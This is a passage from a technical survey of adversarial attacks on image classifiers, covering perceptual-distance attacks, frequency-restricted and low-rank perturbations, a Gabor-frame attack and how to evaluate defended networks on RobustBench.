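LPIPS needs a network to supply the activations. Laidlaw and colleagues call an attack self-bounded if that network is the target itself, and externally bounded if it is a separate, fixed network. They compared the two on a ResNet-50 trained with perceptual training. They set the limit at 0.25 for self-bounded attacks and 0.5 for external ones, because distances computed with AlexNet tend to be about twice as large as those computed with a ResNet-50.

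| Attack | Measuring network | Accuracy with bisection | Accuracy with Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | The target itself | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| PPGD | AlexNet | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LPA | The target itself | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| LPA | AlexNet | 4.2% | 2.4% |

This network withstands LPA on 40% to 54% of images when its own activations are used to measure distance, but it fails on nearly all of them when AlexNet's are used. One likely reason is that the network computes its class scores from the activations of its last convolutional stage, which also count towards the distance in the self-bounded attack. That attack therefore has to change the label by changing activations that the distance limit restricts. With AlexNet as the measure, the attack can look for changes that affect the target network's scores but barely affect AlexNet's activations.

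A self-bounded limit also means something different for every network. If a network's inner layers react strongly to faint changes, all distances are large and the attacker has little room, so the network may look more robust than it is. If they react weakly, the same limit allows much larger changes to the picture. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used AlexNet to measure distance in all their main evaluations. They chose it because its distances best matched the answers in a crowd study of how visible the attacks were.

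Adversarial changes can also mislead an external measure, since AlexNet is itself a neural network. *BiRQA* (2026), which proposes a new image-quality measure, tested LPIPS under the fast gradient sign method and found that its agreement with human ratings declined as the allowed perturbation grew. Hardening the measure helps only partly. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), an adversarially trained version of LPIPS averaged 7.0% accuracy under L-infinity attack and 12.3% under L2 attack, across six groups of image distortions. The best measure based on CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, reached 29.2% and 27.0%.

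A small LPIPS value is only a rough guide to what people see, even when an attack doesn't target LPIPS. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for adversarial changes of 8/255, close to the 0.074 for cropping a picture by two pixels and resizing it. Some of the adversarial changes were still visible on close inspection. LPA does target the measure, searching for pictures that the target model misclassifies but that are close to the original in AlexNet's features. Some of these pictures may exploit AlexNet's insensitivity to certain changes and look more altered to a person than the distance suggests.

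## Attacks shaped by frequency, orientation or low rank

An attacker can also add a number to every pixel value, as PGD does, but restrict the patterns that these numbers form. Some attacks allow only changes that vary slowly across the picture. Others favour changes built from a few simple row-and-column patterns. The newest, which Kouni and colleagues presented in 2026, penalises changes by a different amount for each combination of position and frequency. When they tested it on defended networks that had not been used to create its images, it succeeded about twice as often as AutoAttack.

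### Low-frequency perturbations

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) expresses a row of n pixel values as a sum of n cosine waves, from a constant level (k = 0) to a wave that rises and falls from one pixel to the next (k = n − 1). The strength of wave k in the row x₀, …, xₙ₋₁ is

cₖ = λₖ · sum over j of xⱼ cos( (2j + 1)kπ / 2n ),

where λ₀ = √(1/n) and every other λₖ = √(2/n). For a whole picture, the transform runs along the rows and then along the columns.

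The four-pixel perturbations (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both have an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of 2, so a limit on either norm doesn't distinguish them. The DCT does, because the slow wave k = 1 makes up 85% of the squared length of the first perturbation, while the fastest wave, k = 3, makes up 85% of the second.

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) restricted the boundary attack, which works by trial and error using only the network's decisions, to low-frequency perturbations. The restricted attack needed fewer queries. It also got past two defences that process the image before classification, JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of colour levels, because both leave low frequencies mostly unchanged.

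It was unclear whether low frequencies were the reason, or whether any smaller search space would have helped as much. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated the two explanations by experiment. Their attack transforms the perturbation, sets some coefficients to zero with a mask m, and transforms it back before adding it to the picture:

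maximise L(θ, x + IDCT(m · DCT(δ)), y) over δ.

IDCT is the inverse discrete cosine transform. On ImageNet images of 299 by 299 pixels, one mask kept the lowest-frequency 128 by 128 coefficients, about 18% of the total. Other masks kept the same number of high-frequency, middle-frequency or randomly chosen coefficients. The low-frequency mask always did best, so the size of the search space does not explain its advantage.

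The main target was an ImageNet network trained partly on adversarial images made with other networks. The four best defences in a 2017 competition all put a filter in front of this network. The table gives transfer success rates that Sharma and colleagues measured on 1,000 images, with ten attack steps and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The filter in the last column is the denoiser from the winning defence.

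| Networks used to make the images | Frequencies allowed | Undefended target | Adversarially trained target | Adversarially trained target with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary networks | All | 70% | 18% | 21% |
| Three ordinary networks | Low | 65% | 46% | 48% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | All | 19% | 13% | 5.8% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | Low | 62% | 60% | 60% |

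Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. The last row supports this, but in the second row adversarial training still gave some protection: attack success was 46%, compared with 65% without it. Using low frequencies also did not make attacks more successful when both the source and the target were undefended.

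In a white-box test with one step, the low-frequency attack beat the unrestricted attack on the adversarially trained network. With ten steps, it had no advantage because both attacks succeeded consistently. At 16/255, this network therefore had little resistance to any multi-step attack that used its own gradients, so results on it are a poor guide to networks trained with PGD.

The one PGD-trained network in the study, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, gave the opposite result, with attacks succeeding less often when restricted to low frequencies. At 8/255, the white-box success rate was 54.6% with all frequencies, 37.0% with the lowest 8 by 8 coefficients and 26.5% with the lowest 4 by 4. These rates appear to include the 12.9% of unaltered images that the network misclassified. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to image size, since 32 by 32 pixels can hold only a limited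 range of frequencies, but the different training could explain it just as well.

At 16/255, low-frequency perturbations limited to 128 by 128 coefficients or fewer were also visible, though a picture of a standing woman was still recognizable. Unrestricted perturbations of the same size were not noticeable. The same L-infinity budget therefore permits much more visible changes at low frequencies, which may explain part of the attack's strength.

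### Which frequencies defended networks are sensitive to

RBC Borealis, the laboratory behind the study, attributed the weakness to attack algorithms almost always finding high-frequency perturbations, so that training on their output rarely includes low-frequency ones. Later evidence suggests otherwise for networks trained with PGD. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that PGD perturbations against an ordinary network had relatively more high-frequency content than natural pictures, while those against an adversarially trained network resembled natural pictures, in which low frequencies dominate. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also found that perturbations against robust networks tend towards low frequencies. PGD training would therefore expose a network to many low-frequency perturbations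 once it has become somewhat robust.

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) measured vulnerability by attacking one DCT frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks were most vulnerable at high frequencies and adversarially trained ones at low frequencies. On ImageNet, both kinds of network had similar patterns of vulnerability across frequencies, and adversarial training improved robustness at every frequency. This conflicts with the idea that ImageNet defences protect only against high frequencies. However, the attack budget was 4/255, a quarter of the earlier one, and the training method was different.

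The CIFAR-10 results from the two studies are compatible, though they look contradictory. Maiya and colleagues compared one frequency with another, whereas Sharma and colleagues compared a low-frequency band with the whole spectrum. A low-frequency attack can be stronger than a high-frequency attack and still weaker than one that may use both. Maiya and colleagues' attack also reintroduced some of the high frequencies it had filtered out, because under an L-infinity budget each step keeps only the sign of the filtered gradient, which turns smooth waves into square ones.

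They also found that networks trained on low-frequency perturbations resisted them well, so the weakness isn't inherent to low frequencies.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, removed all but the lowest frequencies from finished adversarial images, then gradually restored the rest. With ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell to zero as the higher frequencies returned. Two adversarially trained networks showed no such collapse. Their accuracy was already lower on adversarial images than on clean ones at low and middle frequencies, so these frequencies accounted for much of the lost accuracy.

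The type of network matters too. Chen and colleagues found that low and middle frequencies were also the damaging ones for vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, even without adversarial training. On ImageNet, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that PGD perturbations had more middle-frequency content for an ordinary transformer than for an adversarially trained one. For models that combine vision and language, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports almost equal success rates at 8/255, with 79% for low-frequency PGD and 82% for high-frequency PGD. An evaluation that attacks only one band could therefore miss the band where a particular network is weakest.

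### Low-rank perturbations and the Frank–Wolfe method

Another way to impose structure is to treat the perturbation of one colour channel as a matrix, a grid of numbers with rows and columns. A matrix has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row, as in a pattern of straight stripes or a chequerboard. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix A into rank-one patterns,

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

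where each uᵢ is a column and each vᵢᵀ a row of length 1, and the singular value σᵢ is the strength of the pattern. The nuclear norm, also known as the trace norm, is the sum σ₁ + σ₂ + …, while the L2 norm is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

A limit on the nuclear norm favours perturbations made from few patterns. Changing 100 pixels by 1 gives an L2 norm of 10 wherever the pixels are. The nuclear norm is also 10 if they form a horizontal line, which a single pattern describes, but it is 100 if they form a diagonal line, which takes 100 patterns of strength 1. Under the same nuclear-norm limit, pixels in the diagonal line can therefore change only a tenth as much as those in a horizontal or vertical line of the same length.

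Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2022), in *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks*, limited the nuclear norm to ε and searched with the Frank–Wolfe method, an optimisation procedure from the 1950s. With G for the gradient of the loss at the current picture, each round has two stages:

1. **Linear step.** Treat the loss as linear and find the best perturbation S anywhere in the allowed set. This means maximising the sum of GᵢⱼSᵢⱼ over all pixels, subject to a nuclear norm of at most ε. The answer is S = ε u₁v₁ᵀ, where u₁ and v₁ belong to the largest singular value of G.
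2. **Averaging.** Replace the current perturbation δ by (1 − γ)δ + γS, and choose γ between 0 and 1 by a line search.

The linear step yields a rank-one pattern because a linear function on a convex set reaches its maximum at a corner. The corners of the nuclear-norm ball are the rank-one matrices of norm ε. The corners of the L-infinity ball are the grids in which every value is +ε or −ε, so the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the full budget.

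Suppose the gradient for a two-by-two patch of pixels has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). It is the sum of a uniform pattern of 4s, with singular value 8, and a weaker chequerboard of +1 and −1, with singular value 2. With ε = 2, the linear step raises all four pixels by 1 and leaves out the chequerboard, whereas ordinary gradient ascent would keep both patterns.

If the perturbation starts at zero, its rank is at most t after t rounds. For a channel of 224 by 224 pixels, describing a rank-one pattern takes 448 numbers, while an arbitrary perturbation takes 50,176. The method needs no projection, since an average of two points in a convex set stays inside the set. Each round also takes less computation than in PGD, which would have to project onto a nuclear-norm ball and so compute the full singular value decomposition, whereas this method needs only the leading pair of singular vectors.

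A low-rank perturbation can have high frequency, as a fine chequerboard has rank one, but Kazemi and colleagues describe the visible effect of theirs as a kind of blurring. They can confine it to part of a picture by dividing the pixels into groups, such as object and background, and summing the groups' nuclear norms. Each linear step then places its pattern in a single group. Weights on the groups can direct larger changes to areas that vary a lot, where people are less likely to notice them.

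The attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet network to almost zero with about half the L2 distortion of attacks such as PGD. This comparison is less impressive if PGD had an L-infinity budget, as it did in the researchers' own illustration, because such an attack isn't designed to keep the L2 norm small and usually changes most pixels as much as the budget allows. The perturbations sometimes extended beyond the main object. *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (2020), an earlier account of the method, reports that on MNIST they changed nearly every pixel, by 1 to 5 levels out of 255.

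### Frames and Gabor frames

Each DCT coefficient describes a wave that runs across the whole picture, so it does not show where a change occurs. Kouni and colleagues use a representation that includes position as well as frequency, which requires more coefficients than there are pixels.

A basis for an n-dimensional space has exactly n vectors. A frame also spans the space but may have more. Formally, the vectors ψ₁, …, ψ_N are a frame if there are constants 0 < A ≤ B such that every x satisfies

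A‖x‖² ≤ sum over i of |⟨x, ψᵢ⟩|² ≤ B‖x‖²,

where ⟨x, ψᵢ⟩ is the inner product, which measures how much of ψᵢ there is in x. The lower bound ensures that no x other than zero can escape all the measurements.

Three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, form a frame for two dimensions. If the first arrow is (1, 0), the point x = (1, 0) has coefficients 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying each arrow by its coefficient, adding the results and multiplying the sum by 2/3 gives back x. The three coefficients always add up to zero, so the third is redundant, and a triple such as (1, 1, 1) does not correspond to any point in the plane.

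The matrix Ψ turns x into its N coefficients, and its pseudo-inverse Ψ⁺ turns them back into x. Because the coefficients are redundant, an attacker who changed them freely could produce a set that matches no image. Kouni and colleagues therefore allow only changes of the form w = Ψδ, where δ is an ordinary pixel perturbation.

A Gabor frame consists of copies of one smooth bump, the window g, moved to different positions and multiplied by waves of different frequencies. For a row of n pixels, the vector for position k and frequency p has the values

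ψₖ,ₚ(j) = exp(2πi βpj/n) · g(j − αk), for j = 0, …, n − 1.

The exponential is a wave, where i is the square root of −1. The number α sets the spacing between positions and β sets the spacing between frequencies, so the frame has N = n²/(αβ) vectors. Kouni and colleagues chose Gabor frames partly because similar functions describe how cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and partly because the frames suit the local, oriented patterns common in photographs.

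### Coherence weights and the ellipsoid

If many frame vectors overlap, a single change in the picture shows up in all their coefficients and would count many times. The attack corrects for this with a weight based on coherence, which measures how much a vector overlaps with the rest of the frame:

dᵢ = 1 / ( τ + |sum over j of ⟨ψᵢ, ψⱼ⟩| / (N − 1) ).

A vector with a large total overlap receives a small weight. The constant τ, set to 0.000001, prevents division by zero. The squared size of a perturbation is the weighted sum of its squared coefficients, and the budget limits it:

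sum over i of dᵢ |⟨δ, ψᵢ⟩|² = δᵀMδ ≤ ε², with M = Ψ\*DΨ.

D is the diagonal matrix of the weights, and Ψ\* is the conjugate transpose of Ψ. The permitted perturbations form an ellipsoid that is long in the directions where M assigns a low penalty and short where the penalty is high. If M were the identity matrix, the ellipsoid would be the ordinary L2 ball.

For two pixels, suppose M has the rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Raising both pixels by 0.1 gives δᵀMδ = 0.08. Raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 gives 0.02, although the L2 norm is the same. A limit of ε² = 0.08 therefore allows the pixels to change by 0.1 in the same direction or by 0.2 in opposite directions.

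The frame in the experiments was quite coarse in frequency. Kouni and colleagues used α = 1 and a bell-shaped Hann window as long as the row. They set β to 112 for ImageNet, where n = 224, and to 16 for CIFAR-100 (32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 categories), where n = 32. These settings give a position at every pixel but only n/β = 2 frequencies. One has no oscillation, and the other changes sign from each pixel to the next. Applied along rows and columns, the two frequencies produce broad bumps that are plain, finely striped horizontally or vertically, or finely chequered. There are no diagonal stripes, so this frame uses little of the orientation sensitivity Gabor functions are known for.

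These settings have two further consequences, which follow from the formulas if the windows wrap around at the edge of the picture, as is usual for discrete Gabor frames. First, every frame vector has the same total overlap with the others, so all the weights dᵢ are equal and the coherence weighting does not affect the shape of the ellipsoid. Second, the ellipsoid is extremely long and thin. In one row of a CIFAR-100 picture, it allows a wave that repeats every four pixels to have about 1,500 times the L2 norm of a uniform brightening. A pattern that changes sign at every pixel is limited as tightly as uniform brightening, so the set mainly allows middle frequencies.

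### The gradient step and the projection

The attack starts from zero and alternates a step with a projection, like PGD. With g̃ for the gradient of the loss, the steepest direction inside the ellipsoid solves

maximise g̃ᵀu, subject to uᵀMu ≤ 1.

The solution gives the update

δ ← δ + γ · M⁻¹g̃ / √(g̃ᵀM⁻¹g̃),

where γ is the step size. If M has complex entries, the attack uses only their real parts. Multiplying by M⁻¹ is a form of preconditioning: it strengthens the gradient in cheap directions and weakens it in expensive ones. The perceptual step in PPGD works in the same way, except that its matrix comes from a network's activations and changes with the picture. Here M is fixed in advance.

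In the two-pixel example, if the gradient is (3, 1), ordinary gradient ascent raises both pixels. The preconditioned direction is (0.75, −0.25), which lowers the second pixel. That change alone slightly reduces the loss, but moving the pixels in opposite directions incurs a much smaller penalty than moving them together. For the same penalty, the preconditioned direction raises the loss by 2.0, compared with 1.7 for the plain gradient.

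If the new perturbation costs more than ε², the attack replaces it with the closest point of the ellipsoid in L2 distance:

δ ← (I + 2λM)⁻¹δ.

I is the identity matrix, and the number λ > 0 has to bring the cost to exactly ε². To find it, the attack rewrites δ in terms of the eigenvectors of M, which are the axes of the ellipsoid. If μᵢ is the cost along axis i and ζᵢ the component of δ along it, λ solves

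sum over i of μᵢζᵢ² / (1 + 2λμᵢ)² = ε².

The left side falls steadily as λ grows, so the equation has only one solution. Bisection finds it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. For the perturbation (0.3, 0.1) in the two-pixel example, λ is about 0.146. The projection divides the part shared by both pixels by 2.17 but the difference between them by only 1.29. The result is roughly (0.17, 0.015).

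For a two-dimensional image, the attack handles each colour channel separately and applies M to both the rows and the columns. After the last step, it clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

### Transfer between defended networks

Kouni and colleagues tested ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones from RobustBench, including some that add defences such as smoothing or sparser internal features. They compared their Gabor attack with AutoAttack and with Fourier PGD, a PGD attack that also filters the image's frequencies. They gave AutoAttack and Fourier PGD an L-infinity budget, and set the Gabor attack's budget so that its ellipsoid had the same volume as the L-infinity ball.

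The Gabor attack had a higher success rate than AutoAttack when images made on one network were tested on another, but almost the same rate when the source and target were the same network. The table gives the average success rate over all pairs of different networks within each group, with the L-infinity budget at the top of each column.

| Networks | Attack | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 16/255 |
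|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | Gabor frame | 63.4% | 63.5% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| RobustBench | AutoAttack | 30.9% | 41.6% | 44.4% | 64.9% |
| RobustBench | Fourier PGD | 32.1% | 39.7% | 46.0% | 58.5% |
| Ordinary | Gabor frame | 74.5% | 75.4% | 96.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary | AutoAttack | 33.6% | 44.0% | 90.1% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary | Fourier PGD | 32.8% | 42.7% | 74.2% | 77.6% |

At the smaller budgets, the Gabor attack transferred between RobustBench networks about twice as often as AutoAttack or Fourier PGD. Kouni and colleagues attribute this to different networks being sensitive to the same particular frequencies, which a perturbation set built from a frame can reach. AutoAttack is a weak comparison for transfer because Croce and Hein designed it to test a network directly, but Fourier PGD, which also works with frequencies, did no better.

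### Why doubling the budget changed so little

For the RobustBench networks, doubling the budget raised AutoAttack's transfer rate by 11 points on ImageNet and 20 points on CIFAR-100. The Gabor attack's rate rose by 0.1 points on ImageNet and fell by 1.3 on CIFAR-100. The fall may be due to chance, since Kouni and colleagues report that the standard deviation between runs was typically below 0.05 in accuracy, or 5 percentage points if accuracy runs from 0 to 1. Still, doubling the budget should normally raise an attack's rate unless something else is limiting it.

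The step size is one possible explanation. Each step has a size of exactly γ, measured with M, and these tests use 20 steps, so the perturbation cannot be larger than 20γ. If 20γ is less than the smaller budget, the projection never changes the perturbation and both budgets produce the same attack. In that case, the volume rule would not have affected the size of the perturbations, and the comparison with AutoAttack would depend on a step size chosen separately. Kouni and colleagues do not report γ or whether it grew with the budget.

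Another possibility is that even the smaller budget was large enough to leave the attack little to gain from a larger one. Matching volumes does not prevent this, since an ellipsoid can be very short in a few directions and very long in many others. With the published settings, some middle-frequency waves use so little of the budget that they may reach the limits of the pixel range, black and white, before exhausting it. In that case the altered pictures should look heavily patterned. The few examples in the paper are evidence against this, as they have higher SSIM scores than those of the two competing attacks, even at the larger budgets. But a few pictures are weak evidence about the average, and Kouni and colleagues do not give the typical L-infinity or L2 size of their perturbations.

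Numerical error could also contribute. For one row of an ImageNet image, the largest and smallest penalties in M differ by a factor of about 300 billion, under the same assumptions as before. The step and the projection both need an inverse, but standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, too few to invert such a matrix reliably. The computed attack may therefore differ from the one in the formulas, unless the code uses higher precision or stabilises the inverse.

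Running the attack at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 would show whether success depends on the budget, and reporting how often the projection is active would settle the question about the step size. Testing random perturbations of the same size and frequency content would show how much of the 63.4% comes from following gradients and how much from degrading the picture. It is unclear whether the 63.4% includes pictures that the target network misclassified before the attack.

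Testing the shared-sensitivities explanation requires a control like Sharma and colleagues' masks, which fixed the number of coefficients the attack could use and varied only which ones. For the Gabor attack, this would mean comparing ellipsoids of equal volume and elongation whose long axes point towards different frequencies. Kouni and colleagues tested only one window and one pair of spacings per dataset, and left other weightings and transforms to future work.

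## Test images, defended models and ready-made benchmarks

An attack's success rate depends on the test images and the networks as well as on the attack. Kouni and colleagues' Gabor attack, for example, transferred between defended networks 63.4% of the time on ImageNet and 85.1% on CIFAR-100. The two tests differed in image size, number of classes, budget and networks, so nobody can tell from these figures which difference mattered. An evaluator has to choose the data set, networks and individual images deliberately, or use a benchmark whose designers have already done so.

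### The usual data sets

Most tests of adversarially trained classifiers use one of four collections of photographs.

| Data set | Image size in pixels | Classes | Customary L-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 4/255 |
| ImageNet-100 | 224 × 224 | 100 | 4/255 |

The ImageNet budget for each pixel value is half the CIFAR budget, but an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values. An attacker who uses the full budget on every value reaches an L2 norm of about 6.1 on ImageNet and 1.7 on CIFAR. Image size affects structured attacks too. A flow of 1.6 pixels, the limit in Jordan and colleagues' version of StAdv, is 5% of the width of a CIFAR image and 0.7% of the width of an ImageNet image.

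More classes make a network easier to attack, since there are more wrong labels close to the right one. The RobustBench leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both include one training recipe, with the same architecture and budget. The CIFAR-10 network has 93.25% accuracy on clean images and 70.69% under attack, while the CIFAR-100 network has 75.22% and 42.66%. The attack therefore caused misclassification of 24% of the images that were correctly classified when clean on CIFAR-10, and 43% on CIFAR-100.

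Under structured attacks, too, adversarially trained models can score much higher on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) averaged accuracy over eight attacks that have no pixel-norm limit. ResNet-50 networks trained against L-infinity changes of 8/255 scored 10.0% on ImageNet and 17.5% on ImageNet-100. A wider network trained against changes of the same size scored 39.8% on CIFAR-10, though some attack settings differed. CIFAR-10 is popular because experiments on it need little computation, but a good score on it is weak evidence of how the same training would do on ImageNet.

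### RobustBench

Besides its public leaderboard, RobustBench has a library of defended networks that anyone can download. Its founders started it because more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had appeared and it was still unclear which defences worked. RobustBench accepts a defence only under three conditions:

- The gradient of the output with respect to the picture is generally not zero.
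- The network always gives the same output for the same picture.
- Computing the output does not involve an optimisation loop, such as repeatedly adjusting the picture before classifying it.

Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder to run but don't make the network much more robust. The rules keep the standard test reliable, but they also exclude from the leaderboard any network that adds random noise to its inputs.

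The leaderboard has separate rankings for L-infinity attacks, L2 attacks and common corruptions such as fog, which involve no attacker. Every network in the L-infinity and L2 rankings is tested with AutoAttack. The maintainers also welcome adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. If an adaptive attack causes more errors than AutoAttack, the leaderboard ranks the network by the lower accuracy, called its "best known robust accuracy".

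The table gives the leaders for each norm. The number of models comes from *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust networks lose. The scores for the CIFAR L-infinity rankings are from April 2026. The scores for the other two rankings are from a copy of the project's documentation made in August 2025 by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

| Ranking | Models | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
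|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The numbers after "WideResNet" give the depth in layers and the width relative to a basic design. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 method scores 44.04% in the first ranking, so robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 percentage points since then. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* found no CIFAR-10 entry published after 2024, so progress seems to have slowed, or at least researchers have stopped submitting.

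Small differences in rank mean little. The two best ImageNet networks in the Ecosyste.ms copy have 59.68% and 59.56% robust accuracy, a difference of six images in the standard 5,000-image evaluation.

### What to record about a defended network

The training norm and budget come first because they determine which perturbations the network has learned to resist. The training budget can differ from the test budget. Several networks in the 8/255 ranking were trained at 0.031 (about 7.9/255), and the gap is much larger in other studies.

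Architecture can matter as much as the training method. RobustBench lists three CIFAR-10 networks that one research group trained on 100 million synthetic images each. The smallest, a PreActResNet-18, has 58.50% robust accuracy, a WideResNet-28-10 has 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 has 66.10%. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the first layer, which cuts a picture into patches, with a short series of convolutions. This made their networks more robust to L-infinity attacks, and helped even more against L1 and L2 attacks, which the training had not included. An evaluator who compares two defences on different architectures could mistake an effect of the architecture for an effect of the defence.

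Training data has a similar influence. The group that trained those three CIFAR-10 networks had earlier trained the WideResNet-70-16 design with and without extra photographs. The extra photographs raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. The leaderboard's extra-data column does not count synthetic images, so the leading CIFAR-10 network is listed as using no extra data. Only a footnote mentions that its training used 300 million synthetic images.

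### Added layers and mixtures of classifiers

Some entries are adversarially trained networks with an extra operation added afterwards. MeanSparse, for instance, adds one that replaces feature values close to their average with the average. Small perturbations then have less effect on the features, but the gradient also vanishes wherever the operation replaces a value. An adaptive attack can avoid this problem by running the real network forwards and using a smooth substitute for the operation when it computes the gradient.

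The table compares such networks with the ones they extend. The network in the third row adds a block that computes features by solving a differential equation. The strongest known attack on it combined AutoAttack with adversarial images made on the original network.

| Original network | Addition | Original, robust accuracy | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
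| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | Differential-equation block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases, the addition seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but the extended network did slightly worse than the original when properly attacked. A structured attack that relies on ordinary gradients could have the same problem and make the addition look effective.

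Other entries combine the outputs of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-100, a mixture called MixedNUTS has higher clean accuracy than the leading single network (83.08% versus 75.22%) and slightly lower robust accuracy (41.80% versus 42.66%). But its behaviour under a structured attack depends on both networks, only one of which was adversarially trained.

Kouni and colleagues tested a selection of this kind. Besides plain adversarial training, they list sparsity, "stochastic smoothing" and regularised adversarial training. They cite MeanSparse for sparsity, and the works they cite for the other two are both mixtures of an ordinary and a robust network, according to RobustBench. Their average transfer rate of 63.4% on ImageNet therefore covers several kinds of defence. If an attack succeeded against 40% of images on plain adversarially trained networks and 80%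 on mixtures, the average over an equal number of each would be 60%, which is 20 percentage points away from both rates. To learn about adversarial training, an evaluator should report the plain networks separately and test every extended network alongside the network it extends.

Related networks are also a problem in transfer tests, because an image made using one network will probably fool a slightly modified copy of it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore checked where each network came from. Of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks on RobustBench, they excluded seven: two that they had already used to generate their images, two smaller versions of those, and three built on top of them.

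### Four robust ImageNet networks

The four networks that Reznik and colleagues used to generate pictures for a study of human and machine categorisation are a reasonable first sample for testing a structured attack. All four had plain adversarial training on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and three PGD steps. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 and Swin-L are transformers. The accuracies were measured on one random sample of 1,000 validation images, and both attacks had a budget of 4/255.

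| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

AutoAttack accuracy ranges from 42.2% to 62.3%, which is wide enough to show whether networks that resist pixel changes better also resist a structured attack better. However, the effects of architecture and size cannot be separated in this sample, because the two strongest networks are more than twice as large as the others. ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule and weaker data augmentation than the other three, which trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training images). All four networks were trained with the same norm, so comparing training norms requires adding L2-trained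 networks.

The Ecosyste.ms copy of the leaderboard lists the same Swin-L at 59.56% robust accuracy, nearly three points lower than in the table, and ConvNeXt-L at 58.48%. Chance could explain the difference, since the 95% margin of error is about three points with 1,000 images and an accuracy near 60%. Both networks also did slightly better on the clean images in the smaller sample, so those images may have been easier.

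### Which images to attack

A random sample of test images gives an unbiased estimate of robust accuracy, but small samples are unreliable. The RobustBench documentation on Ecosyste.ms includes a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which the network classified 46 correctly. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks made it misclassify 20 of those, leaving 26, or 52% of the sample. The network's robust accuracy on the full test is higher, at 59.53%, even though that test uses all four attacks and should be harder. With 50 images, the margin of error is almost 14 points.

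The success rate in the same run also depends on which images are counted. The attack succeeded on 43% of the 46 pictures that the network had classified correctly. The rate rises to 48% if the four pictures that the network misclassified before the attack also count as successes.

Testing only on correctly classified images excludes errors the network makes without an attack, so the success rate reflects the attack's effect. But each network is then tested on a different set of images. In Reznik and colleagues' sample, ResNet-101 would be tested on 710 images and Swin-L on 797. Swin-L's additional images are probably harder ones that it only just classifies correctly, which makes them easier to attack and so favours the weaker network. Using only images that all the networks classify correctly solves that problem, but these images are easier than average, so all the networks look more robust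 than they are.

Choosing only confidently classified images strengthens this bias in favour of the defence, because an image given a 99% probability for its correct label usually takes a larger change to misclassify than one given 40%. The selection is also easy to distort by accident, since rescaling a network's output scores changes how many images pass a confidence threshold.

The simplest solution is to attack a random sample and report clean and robust accuracy on the same images. Readers can then calculate the success rate among correctly classified images. For the four networks in the table, AutoAttack's success rate on these images ranges from 22% for Swin-L to 41% for ResNet-101.

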